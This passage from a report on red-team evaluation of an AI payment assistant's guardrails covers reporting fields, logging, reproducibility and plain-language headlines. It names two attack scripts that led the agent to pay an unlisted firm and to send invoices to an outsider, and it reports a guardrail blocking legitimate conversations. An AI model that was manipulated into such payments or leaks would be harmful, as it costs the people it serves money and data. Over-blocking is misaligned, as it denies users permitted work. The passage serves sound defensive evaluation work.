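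| Permissions | Tools, spending limits and steps that need human approval | An agent that can't make payments will pass every payment test |
| Script source | Writers, dates, number of distinct ideas, and which scripts the developers had seen | Separates a regression test from a test of new attacks |
| Attempts | Runs per script, memory between runs, and guardrail versions tried earlier | Shows the unit of analysis and any selection of the best result |
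| Judge | Definition of a breach, judging method and measured error rates | Allows the auditor to correct the breach rate |
| Exclusions | Number of dropped runs, with reasons | If 20 more runs had been dropped and all were breaches, the rate would be 9%, not 3% |
| Benign results | Number and source of legitimate tasks, how many the guardrail blocked, and how many the agent completed | Reveals over-blocking and broken agents |
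| Failures by severity | Each successful script, its number of breaches and the harm | Keeps a stolen payment from counting the same as a minor lapse |

The report should also say who ran the test and who paid for it. *Audit Cards (2025)* warns that companies have strong incentives to influence how auditors report, and that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading.

The company should keep the full log of every conversation as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that testers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the original experiment in great detail. The logs also make it easier to check whether someone else can reproduce the result. An auditor who reruns the 60 scripts on the same version should see breaches from scripts 17 and 42. Even if each script gets through only 60% of the time, the chance that neither gets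 through in five runs each is about 1 in 10,000. A rerun with no breaches from either script would therefore suggest that something had changed, such as the model or the agent's permissions. The auditor couldn't make this check with only the total of nine breaches.

The headline, "97% blocked", needs rewriting too. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network agree that people without specialist knowledge should be able to understand the main findings. The company could write: "Two of our 60 attack scripts got past the assistant almost every time. One caused a payment to an unlisted firm, and the other sent invoices to an outsider. The guardrail also blocked 1 of 100 legitimate conversations." A manager could use this to decide whether to let the assistant make payments.

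The company shouldn't publish the scripts. ISED recommends giving developers the detailed findings they need for repairs, sharing sensitive material with trusted outside bodies under suitable controls, and keeping anything that would help an attacker out of public reports. The company's public report can still include the counts, the harms, and how the scripts were written and checked.
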